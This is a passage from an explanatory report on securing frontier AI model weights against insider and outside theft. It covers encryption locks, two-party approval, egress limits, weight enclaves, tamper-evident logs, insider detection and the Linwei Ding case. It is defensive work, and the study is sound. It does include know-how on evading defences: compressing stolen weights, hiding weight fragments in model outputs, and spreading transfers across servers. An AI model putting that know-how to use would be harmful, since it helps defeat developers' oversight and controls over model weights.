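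Both defences are easier to apply to a server that repeats the same calculation than to research. The draft leaves open whether they are feasible for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Locks built into the model

Confidential computing protects the environment in which a model runs, such as Google's Private AI Compute. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that a working copy that leaks from such an environment is as useful to a thief as the original. Their system, ADALOC, is designed to make the stolen copy useless by removing a small set of weights that have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

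ADALOC uses some of the model's weights as the key. To lock the model, the owner records the positions and values of these weights and sets them to zero. An authorised user unlocks it by writing the values back. Earlier locks could fail when the owner trained the model further, because the training changed the weights that held the lock. ADALOC restricts later training to the key weights, so the rest of the model never changes and the owner only has to send out a new key.

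Wang and colleagues tested ADALOC on six image and language models. With the key, the updated models performed about as well as models whose weights had all been retrained. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test of sorting small pictures into 100 categories, fell to 1.02 per cent, about the same as random guessing. Under earlier locks, unauthorised users could still get up to 87.01 per cent accuracy.

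These results may not apply to the laboratory's model. One of the language models tested was BERT, whose larger version has about 340 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the laboratory's. In the threat model, the thief also has only a limited amount of suitable training data. Wang and colleagues argue that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but a thief only needs values that work about as well as the originals, and he already has the rest of the model to start from. For a state with plenty of data and computing power, finding such values might be much cheaper than training a new model.

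A lock also doesn't help while the model is running, because the key weights are then in memory with all the others. Wang and colleagues rely on protected hardware to store and release the key, and treat attacks on that hardware as outside their scope. For stored copies, ordinary encryption already makes a stolen file useless, and far better evidence supports it. ADALOC would help most if someone stole a decrypted copy of the locked model but not the key, for example from a system that keeps the two apart until the model runs.

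## What stops an authorised employee from taking the weights?

Encryption and attestation can keep a cloud partner's operators away from the weights, but they are meant to let the laboratory's own engineers in. When Mara loaded the 2-terabyte model to diagnose a fault, she passed every test in the access policy, and she would also have passed if she had planned to sell the model. The decision point can check her vetting, her patched laptop and her approved ticket, which are evidence about her past and her equipment, but it cannot test what she intends to do next.

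The laboratory can require a second person to approve an authorised employee's access to the weights, and it can limit how much data leaves the machines the employee works on. Stronger authentication doesn't help, because the employee is who they claim to be. Stricter access rules help only by letting fewer people in.

### Who may read, and where data may go

Access control determines who may open a file, while information flow control determines where its contents may travel, regardless of who may open it. NIST's catalogue of security controls makes this distinction in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the SL5 draft. For example, the laboratory might have a flow rule that nothing on the debugging servers may move to an office laptop. The rule would apply equally to Mara, an intruder using her account and a badly configured backup program, so the device enforcing it doesn't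 need to identify the sender.

The loading policy's list of approved destinations was a partial flow rule. It stopped Mara from loading the model onto the research cluster, but it didn't cover where she sent a copy once she had one on the debugging servers. To control that, the laboratory needs an enforcement point on every connection out of those servers.

A filter at that point could block files that look like weights, but an employee who knows how the filter works may be able to disguise them. A limit on the number of bytes is harder to get around, because a disguised model is still very large.

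### A second person for every request

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party system for access to model weights. The invented laboratory's version might work like this:

1. Mara touches her security key and states which model she needs, why, and for how long.
2. The system sends the request to a second authorised person.
3. That person touches his own key and approves or refuses.
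4. If he approves, Mara gets access for four hours, after which the system withdraws it automatically.

The time limit is useful even without the second person. If all 15 inference engineers had permanent access to the weights, they would have a combined 2,520 hours of access a week. With 30 approved requests of four hours each, the total falls to 120 hours, or about 5 per cent. An intruder who steals an engineer's account therefore usually can't use it to open the weights. Anthropic says the system also gives its security team less activity to monitor.

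A dishonest engineer can ask for access when she wants it. Over a 10-gigabit link, four hours is enough to copy the whole model nine times. The only obstacle is the second person, who approves her access but doesn't see what she does with it.

### Splitting the key

If the approval step is only software, an administrator who can edit that software can remove the step. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest split knowledge, in which nobody holds a complete decryption key, as one way to enforce two-party authorisation.

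In the simplest version, the laboratory generates a random number as long as the key and combines the two bit by bit, producing a result that also looks random. One person holds the random number and another holds the result. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the key, but anyone with both can recover it.

This is awkward when one of the two is on holiday. A more flexible version lets any two members of a larger group recover the key. In a simplified picture, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member holds a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, which ensures that a single point doesn't rule out any possible key.

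Combining the two shares still produces the complete key. If that happens on Mara's laptop, she can save the key and use it again without asking permission. The laboratory should instead combine the shares inside tamper-resistant hardware, which decrypts the weights for an approved program and never releases the key.

### How much safer are two people than one?

Suppose 40 employees, called custodians here, can request or approve copies of the weights. That is twice the number that RAND would allow to copy them at SL3. Suppose also that each custodian has an illustrative 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, through bribery, blackmail or their own decision to steal, and that these chances are independent.

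```
P(at least one) = 1 − 0.995^40                           ≈ 18%
P(at least two) = 1 − 0.995^40 − 40 × 0.005 × 0.995^39   ≈ 1.7%
```

The laboratory has an 18 per cent chance of having at least one dishonest custodian, who could steal the model if the theft takes only one person. If it takes two, the chance of having enough dishonest custodians falls to 1.7 per cent. With only 10 custodians, these chances are 4.9 per cent and 0.11 per cent.

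Two-party authorisation therefore works best in a small group. Cutting the group from 40 custodians to 10 divides the risk of one compromised custodian by almost four. It divides the risk of two by about 16, because the number of possible pairs falls from 780 to 45.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because people who work together are not independent. Custodians may be friends or married to each other, or share a grievance against their employer. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian can ask her which colleague to approach next. The second person may also be honest but inattentive. At 30 requests a week, he and his colleagues see about 1,500 a year, nearly all legitimate, so approving them can easily become a habit. The table shows how much these problems matter.

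| Chance in a year that a theft gets approval | 40 custodians | 10 custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Theft takes two compromised custodians, independently recruited | 1.7% | 0.11% |
| One in ten lone compromised custodians recruits a colleague | 3.4% | 0.59% |
| Honest colleagues approve half of a thief's requests | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Honest colleagues approve everything | 18% | 4.9% |

In the last row, the second person has no effect. The laboratory could find out which row applies to it by planting requests that a careful colleague should refuse, such as one with a reason that doesn't match any open fault, and counting how many are approved.

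If Mara can choose her own approver, she and an accomplice can approve each other's requests whenever they like. Without an accomplice, she can go to the colleague who asks the fewest questions. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder. If Mara is one of 10 custodians and the laboratory picks her approver at random from the others, she has a one-in-nine chance of getting her accomplice on any given request. A refusal should also alert the security team, so that she can't keep trying until she gets the right person.

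### Two terabytes through a narrow connection

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. According to Anthropic's announcement of its 2025 security measures, the size of model weights can help the defender, because copying them out through a slow connection takes a long time. The limit would be nearly useless for most other secrets, such as a customer list or an email archive, because they are small.

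The table shows how long it would take to send the laboratory's model at three speeds. The last column is based on an assumed 2 per cent chance that the security team notices the theft on any given day.

| Size of the copy | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | Chance of finishing undetected at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days | 2% |
| A quarter, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days | 39% |
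| A sixteenth, 125 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | 79% |

A thief sending the weights out at 10 gigabits per second could finish before anyone has read the first alert. Limiting the transfer rate to 1 megabit per second would give the security team half a year to notice, provided the thief sends the model at full size.

A thief would almost certainly compress the weights. RAND warned about a four-bit copy, which is a quarter of the original size. A thief can compress further than that, because ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of their size. After the repair, the model lost 1.6 per cent accuracy on a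 standard test of knowledge.

The laboratory's model is over 600 times larger than that one, so the result may not carry over. The evidence that larger models are easier to compress comes mainly from measuring how closely the compressed weights match the originals, which only roughly predicts how well the repaired model would work. A cautious laboratory should still plan for the bottom row of the table.

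The last column uses a formula from the same paper. If the chance of detection each day is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The formula treats every day as equally risky, whereas a real security team might catch an unusual transfer in its first hour or never notice it. It still shows why egress limits and monitoring depend on each other. If the team's daily chance of detection rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance of success for the thief with the smallest copy falls from 79 to 30 per cent.

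The limit also has to apply to the whole network. If 100 servers can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can send 100 megabits per second and take the full model in 44 hours instead of 185 days.

### How low can the limit go?

A server that answers customers has to send data out. Suppose the laboratory's model writes 10 billion tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 40 gigabytes, or an average of 3.7 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would cut off most customers, while a limit high enough to serve them all would let someone send out a full copy of the model in 50 days.

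The laboratory can improve this ratio by sending its answers in fewer bits. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early and detailed case for the idea, proposes keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the boundary. The weaker model, which the developer wouldn't much mind losing, learns to imitate the stronger one. The protected side sends almost nothing when the weaker model predicts the next word correctly and more when the two models differ. The copy outside uses those bits to reconstruct the full answer.

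In a small experiment with weak models, this took less than one bit per token. If the laboratory achieved one bit per token, its 10 billion daily tokens would fit into 1.25 gigabytes. Under a daily limit of that size, stealing a full copy would take 1,600 days and stealing a quarter-size copy would take 400.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also argues that text compresses much better than weights, so the defender gains more from compression than the thief does. It suggests a layered design in which the most capable model never writes to customers. A weaker gateway model writes the answers and sends short questions to the stronger model, which replies in only a few bits.

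Redwood Research lists other ways to reduce the data leaving the servers. The servers needn't send back prompts, since customers already have them, and usually needn't send out an AI's intermediate reasoning. Researchers who need large volumes of output can work on machines next to the servers, with a separate limit on the data leaving those machines.

The post's author, who says he isn't a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful extra defence. He was most uncertain about how much text a model will write over its lifetime relative to its size, a figure developers don't publish. Generating images, audio and video would make the ratio much worse.

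### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the software that answers customers could stay under any limit by hiding pieces of the weights in normal replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

A model generates each word partly at random, so a thief can hide data in its output by substituting words of his own. In one scheme, the random numbers come from a known starting value, so a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether the honest software would have given the same answer. Small differences in hardware and software can change an occasional word, so the thief can still hide a little data among those differences.

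On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the hidden data a thief could send to less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise be possible. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, and the stolen one may be worth little. But the checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the laboratory has another machine to protect.

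Redwood Research suggests making slow theft harder still by regularly shuffling a model's internal parts, many of which can change places without affecting its answers. If the laboratory did this every week, pieces copied in different weeks wouldn't fit together unless the thief worked out how to line them up.

### What an egress limit doesn't cover

An egress limit does not stop an employee who can plug a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive into the right machine and walk out with the weights. Small secrets can also get out easily despite the limit. At 1 megabit per second, sending the 500 or more documents that Thiergart says a Google engineer took would need little over an hour, assuming a megabyte each. An intruder could also use the model without supervision where it is already stored. Redwood Research considers that less bad than theft, but still a serious problem.

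Legitimate transfers are a more common problem. When the laboratory releases a new model, it has to move 2 terabytes to its cloud partner, which would take 185 days at a limit of 1 megabit per second. It might raise the limit to 10 gigabits per second for an hour, but 4.5 terabytes could then leave, enough for the legitimate transfer and a second, unauthorised copy.

A safer method is to put the encrypted model on a drive and send it by courier. The courier can't read it, and the key service releases the decryption key only to an attested machine at the destination. The network limit then never has to change, and large transfers become rare physical events that two people can supervise.

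### What Anthropic put in place in 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model required them and described the step as a precaution. Its report mentions more than 100 new controls and describes four in detail.

- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to the weights goes through the approval process described above.
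- **Allowlisted software.** Employees' computers run only programs on an approved list, which blocks simpler kinds of malware.
- **Reviewed code.** Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to the most sensitive code, and some changes need additional reviewers. Claude helps to review routine changes.
- **Egress limits.** Anthropic caps the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights.

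Anthropic called the egress limits preliminary and didn't publish the numbers. It expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that it wasn't yet that difficult in May 2025. The main benefit it reported so far was that setting the limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. It was also still trying to reduce exceptions to its controls.

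The standard aims to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. A footnote defines basic insider risk as coming from someone who does not have access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope. Mara and the colleague who approves her requests would therefore both be out of scope.

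Two-party control still makes theft harder for such people. Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against them but didn't claim it could stop them. Critics have disputed whether it met even the narrower standard. The report is good evidence of what Anthropic built, but it is the company's own account and gives no test results for these controls, so it shows little about how well they work.

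### Working inside a weight enclave

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to stop everyone, including authorised employees, from taking the weights. It would keep the weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated segments of the air-gapped network that hold only the systems that must read the weights directly. These include the systems for training, running and fine-tuning a model and for studying its internals.

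Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Interactive coding is prohibited, so nobody can type commands at a terminal inside. In the current laboratory, authorisation lets Mara open the weights and then decide what to do with them. With an enclave, she would write a diagnostic program outside and submit it for review. The program would run on the weights, and she would receive only its output.

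To steal the model, she would have to get a malicious program through review and then get its output through the egress limit. The program is also more useful to the reviewer than a one-line reason, because it shows exactly what will happen to the weights. A skilled programmer may still be able to hide a harmful step in it.

This slows exploratory work. Suppose a researcher normally tries 20 small changes to an experiment in a day. If each round of testing and signing takes two hours, she can try only four, unless she plans several at once. The draft allows faster work on the rest of the air-gapped network, where unreviewed code may run in confined environments with few privileges. Experiments written by AI models would run there too, away from the weights.

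Hardware would enforce the egress limit at the edge of each enclave, so the limit would hold even if an intruder controlled all the software. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call it the hard cap that works when detection fails. The approach depends on models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues say developers will need other controls if this assumption is wrong. The draft doesn't yet include specific limits.

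Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large to send within the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging updates. If each update were as large as the laboratory's model, one exchange would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The draft describes one speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and exchange drives once a day. It lists as an open question whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to use instead.

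### Five levels of staff

The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. Only these custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times, which also addresses the risk of someone carrying the weights out on a drive.

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the developer also interviews the employee and people who know her. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at higher levels also accept more obligations.

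| Level | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality, and monitoring of her work |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Two-party authorisation; giving notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Better vetting and two-party authorisation reinforce each other. If vetting halved each custodian's chance of being compromised, from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, the chance that two of 10 were compromised would fall by about three-quarters. But this again assumes custodians are compromised independently, and it's hard to know how much vetting reduces the risk, since a well-prepared spy will have a clean record.

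Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter a state willing to spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. They leave open whether governments would have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. But Thiergart argued in 2025 that government methods fit AI companies poorly, because US clearances take too long, strict compartments would slow research too much, and the companies can't replace their many foreign staff. The draft does not yet include an agreed way to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard. It also lists California and Illinois among the places where the law may restrict how closely an employer can monitor its custodians.

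## What can logs and access reviews detect?

If a second approver is careless or corrupt, a thief can get valid access to the weights. The laboratory can then stop the theft only if it notices it. An audit log records what people and programs did, and an access review periodically checks whether they still need each permission they hold.

### What a useful record contains

When Mara loaded the model on Tuesday afternoon, the laboratory's log might have recorded this.

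```
time         Tuesday 14:00:07 to 14:26:47
principal    mara, using diagnose-tool v12
signed in    security key, touched 13:59:48
device       laptop 0417, managed, patched
action       load
resource     production model, version 7, store copy 2
destination  debugging server 3
decision     allow
rule         weights-load, revision 31
attributes   vetting valid to December, confirmed 14:00:06
approver     custodian 08, at 12:52
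purpose      fault diagnosis, ticket 5521
volume       2.00 TB
```

NIST's catalogue of security controls sets a shorter minimum: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved. The extra fields help when something goes wrong. Tom's load that afternoon succeeded only because the copy of his vetting was out of date, but it would look normal in a record that ended at "allow". If the record also includes the age of the vetting value, an investigator can spot the mistake and search for everyone else who got in the same way.

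Logging how much data the server sent can reveal misuse that a record of the access decision can't. If a user had permission to load a 2-terabyte model and the server sent 4 terabytes, the user may have copied it twice. The total is available only when the transfer ends, so the server has to add a second log entry then.

A single refusal in the log is usually a mistake, like Mara's attempt to use the research cluster, but if one account is refused at forty different stores within a minute, that suggests an intruder looking for a way in.

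Most reads of the weights come from programs, so each record should also name the person who started the program. Otherwise, a researcher who copies the weights through a training job appears in the log only as "training job".

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A thief with administrator rights may try to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain exposes the edit. The logging system computes a hash of each entry combined with the hash before it:

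```
h(1) = H(entry 1)
h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)
```

In a hash-chained log, changing entry 500 of 1,000 changes its hash and the 500 hashes that follow. But a thief who can edit the entries can also recompute the hashes, so the chain helps only if someone else holds a recent hash. The laboratory could send the newest hash every minute to a computer that its legal department controls. The thief could then rewrite, without detection, only the entries added since the last hash was sent. The outside copy would also show whether the thief had deleted earlier entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

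Checking one old entry against the latest hash means recomputing every hash after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the system supplies the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An auditor combines them with the entry and checks that the result matches the root she already holds.

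*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while the paper's tree structure needs 3 kilobytes. The tree can also be used to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

### Events that never reach the log

Both methods show that nobody has changed an entry since the system sealed it, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If an administrator switches off logging for ten minutes and copies the model, every hash will still match. The hashes will also match if someone copies a forgotten checkpoint from a machine that keeps no log.

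Comparing independent records of the same activity can reveal such gaps. The 15 inference engineers load the 2-terabyte model 30 times a week in total, so the storage server's log should show 60 terabytes sent to the debugging servers. If the network switches counted 62, the log is missing 2 terabytes, enough for one copy of the model.

An administrator who runs both a server and its log can delete the evidence of her own theft. The laboratory should therefore give the logs to a separate team that has no access to the weights. Each server sends its entries immediately to that team's store, which accepts no edits. Changing what the servers record requires two people. An administrator can still stop her own server from sending entries, but doing so sets off an alarm. Because members of the logging team cannot reach the weights, they would need an accomplice with access to carry out a theft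 that they could then hide.

### Comparing permissions with use

Under the earlier assumptions about job changes, 23 people could read the weights after two years, and eight of them no longer had a reason to. A good access review finds those eight by comparing the permissions people hold with the ones they use and the work they now do.

| Person | Permission | Last used | Current job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
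| Mara | read weights | Tuesday | inference engineer | keep |
| Former inference engineer | read weights | 14 months ago | customer support | remove |
| Storage custodian | delete weights | 5 months ago | storage custodian | keep, because the job rarely requires it |
| Former inference engineer | read weights | last week | researcher | remove, and ask why she used it |

A tool that removes unused permissions would automatically handle the case in the second row. It would miss the case in the last row, which is the most worrying, and might wrongly remove the custodian's permission. The laboratory could let such tools act on their own where a permission can be restored quickly, and have a person decide the other cases.

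Access reviews often fail because they require too many decisions. If 600 employees hold 40 permissions each, their 30 managers have to check 24,000 permissions, or 800 each. At a minute per permission, that takes each manager more than 13 hours. A manager with one free afternoon will probably approve the whole list, especially since only the permissions she removes can bring complaints.

The laboratory can reverse that incentive by making permissions expire unless a manager renews them with a reason. It can also reserve careful review for access to the weights, where spending five minutes on each of the 23 readers would take less than two hours. It could test reviewers, as it tests approvers, by adding 20 obviously wrong entries to their lists without granting the permissions.

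There is little good evidence about how well access reviews work. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian and colleagues (2014) interviewed people who carry out reviews, who described problems with scale, technical complexity and human error. They then compared a new review screen with two existing commercial designs in an experiment with 340 participants. The new screen made people faster in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. This suggests that better software saves reviewers time without necessarily improving their decisions. The experiment didn't measure whether reviews prevent theft.

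Even a perfect quarterly review will miss an administrator who grants herself access on Monday and removes it on Friday, though the log should show both changes. Mara would also pass every review, whatever she was planning, because she needs her access.

### Fixed rules, habits and decoys

To catch someone like Mara, the laboratory has to examine what she does with her access. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as one that raises an alarm whenever anyone loads the weights without a ticket or sends data faster than the egress limit allows. Fixed rules are easy to explain and test, but they detect only what the laboratory anticipated, and an insider may know them well enough to stay just within their limits.

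Anomaly detection instead looks for departures from someone's usual behaviour. Each inference engineer loads a model about twice a week. If the loads happen at random around that average, an alarm set at six loads a week would produce about 13 false alarms a year across the 15 engineers. An alarm set at nine would produce about one every five years, but a thief who made only eight loads a week would never trigger it.

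Real work also varies more than the calculation allows for. During an outage, every engineer may load a model nine times in a week. Comparing Mara with her peer group helps, because if all 15 are busy in the same week, the cause is probably an outage, but if only she is busy, it is worth asking why. A thief can evade both comparisons by changing her behavior slowly. If Mara was already stealing when the system set her baseline, continued theft will look normal.

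A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, such as a fake checkpoint named "final-backup" or a document containing a fake password. Decoys produce few false alarms, although a backup program or a curious colleague can trigger one. They work best against an intruder who is exploring, but they may miss an employee who already knows which file she wants.

### Nine thieves and a thousand innocent alarms

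Suppose the laboratory's systems record 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones.

```
true alarms    10 × 0.9          =     9
false alarms   999,990 × 0.001   ≈ 1,000
true share     9 / (9 + 1,000)   ≈   0.9%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, the alarms take about 168 hours to investigate, and analysts who see a hundred false ones in a row may stop investigating them carefully. Most alarms are false because the base rate, the proportion of events that are malicious, is tiny. Even a small error rate on innocent events then produces far more alarms than the malicious events do.

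Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million records a day, about 20 of which came from attacks. If a detector caught every attack and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Catching a larger share of attacks barely helps. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent adds one true alarm to a thousand false ones.

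The laboratory can do better by watching fewer events or by requiring two signals to agree.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all 1,000,000 events | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One detector, only the 2,000 events that touch the weights | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Two independent detectors must agree, all events | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| The same, but a tenth of one detector's false alarms also set off the other | 8 | 100 | 7.5% |

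The second row is a strong argument for least privilege, which makes detection easier as well as theft harder, but it depends on all 10 malicious events touching the weights at a place the laboratory monitors. The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because two alarms can have the same innocent cause. For example, an engineer who repairs a fault at three in the morning will set off alarms for both unusual hours and unusual volume.

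Counting alarms per person also helps, although false alarms tend to fall on the same few people because some jobs involve unusual activity every day. If the thousand false alarms were spread evenly across 600 employees, each would get one or two, and a thief who set off nine would almost certainly be at the top of the list.

### Tests on simulated companies

Companies rarely publish their logs, so most research on detecting insiders uses synthetic data from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. One widely used version simulates 1,000 employees over 17 months, with more than 32 million records of logins, emails, web visits, file copies and removable drive use. Seventy of the employees turn malicious. In one scenario, an employee starts visiting job websites, then copies data onto a removable drive before leaving.

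Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020) trained detectors on a limited set of labelled CERT data and tested them on insiders who weren't in the training data. *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* reports that the detectors caught up to 85 per cent of malicious insiders with a false positive rate of 0.78 per cent, in some cases within 14 minutes of the first malicious act.

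If those rates apply per employee, they would produce about 60 true alarms and 7 false ones in the simulated company of 1,000. In the invented laboratory, with one thief among 600 staff, they would produce about five false alarms and an 85 per cent chance of a true one. The same detector looks better in the simulation because 7 per cent of the simulated staff are criminals.

The CERT data may also be too easy. *Chimera* (2025) used AI agents to play employees at a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, and included 15 kinds of insider attack. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the new data, compared with 0.99 on CERT's. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are true, and 1 is perfect. The new data is synthetic as well, so detecting attacks in a real company could be harder still.

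*RedChronos* (2025) describes a log analysis system, built on a language model, that the Chinese company Xiaohongshu used in its own security centre. Its developers report that it cut manual log review by about 90 per cent. Use in a working security centre is a more realistic test than a simulation, but the figure measures work saved rather than thieves caught. Nobody can count the insiders that a real company failed to notice, so real logs don't come with a complete list of thefts to test a system against.

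### How Google caught Linwei Ding

The best public record of an insider theft at an AI developer comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the models and applications they supported.

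Google had many of the controls described so far. It identified every device on its corporate network, required two-factor authentication, and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. It also compared badge records with login addresses to trigger an alert if an employee seemed to be in two places at once. The table is based on the prosecutors' account.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google noticed |
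|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | Nothing at the time, though its systems kept a record |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December | Uploaded more files, to a second personal account, from China | The upload, within six days |
| 8 December | Told an investigator he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Not the earlier uploads |
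| 26 December | Resigned | The resignation |
| 29 December | | The Beijing presentation, then the earlier uploads |

Ding pasted text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors told the jury that this bypassed Google's monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). A PDF made this way is a new file, so a system that tracks the original document might not recognise it.

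His pace wouldn't have stood out either. The government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Over almost a year, that averages fewer than four documents a day, which could easily be an engineer's normal reading.

It's unclear how narrowly Google had restricted the documents. Prosecutors said only employees with related duties could open the trade secrets. The defence argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue in the trial, and that some had no confidentiality notice, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If the defence was right about access, Google's security team could have learned almost nothing from seeing one more person open such a document.

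While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days. The badge records were misleading because the scanner recorded the badge but not who was carrying it. Google discovered this by watching camera footage on or about 29 December.

Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after it began and nearly eight months after the uploads to the first account ended. The evidence was already in the logs, but investigators searched the employee's network history only after they learned about his presentation in Beijing.

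Google had good reason to search Ding's transfer history three weeks earlier, on 8 December. Any one of its more than 160,000 employees had only a tiny chance of being a thief, but Ding had just uploaded confidential files to a personal account, which made any other uploads of his far more suspicious. Checking one person's history also takes little work. The delay mattered because he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had already signed the statement by then. A laboratory could make it a rule to search everything a person has transferred whenever it confirms that they leaked something.

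Ding took secrets about infrastructure, including chip designs and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. He wasn't charged with taking model weights, which would have been much harder to hide this way. At an assumed 100 kilobytes a page, the 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the invented laboratory's model. A thief taking the full model over the same period would have to send almost 6 gigabytes a day.

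A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September, Ding received a prison sentence of just under a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026).

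Both sides have since appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### How closely may an employer watch its staff?

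The records that could expose a thief also show when an employee works, whom she writes to, and perhaps that she is ill, looking for another job or talking to a union. They could also identify someone who reported a safety problem to a regulator. Most people in the log, including most of those a detector flags, have done nothing wrong.

European law sets fairly strict limits on monitoring employees. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than necessary. Regulators seldom accept consent as the basis, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his private messages on a work account. It held that courts should consider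 whether the employee had notice, how far the monitoring went, why the employer needed it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, an employer also generally needs its works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

US federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems for business reasons or with consent, though labour law restricts spying on union organising. New York also requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees of large developers when they report catastrophic risks, so a company that used its logs to find and punish them could break the law.

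The laboratory can intrude less on staff privacy by recording every action on the weights but not every keystroke on a laptop. It can replace names in the logs with codes until an alarm goes off, require two people to act together to look up a name, and record searches of the logs. These measures also make it harder for a member of the security team to spy on a colleague.

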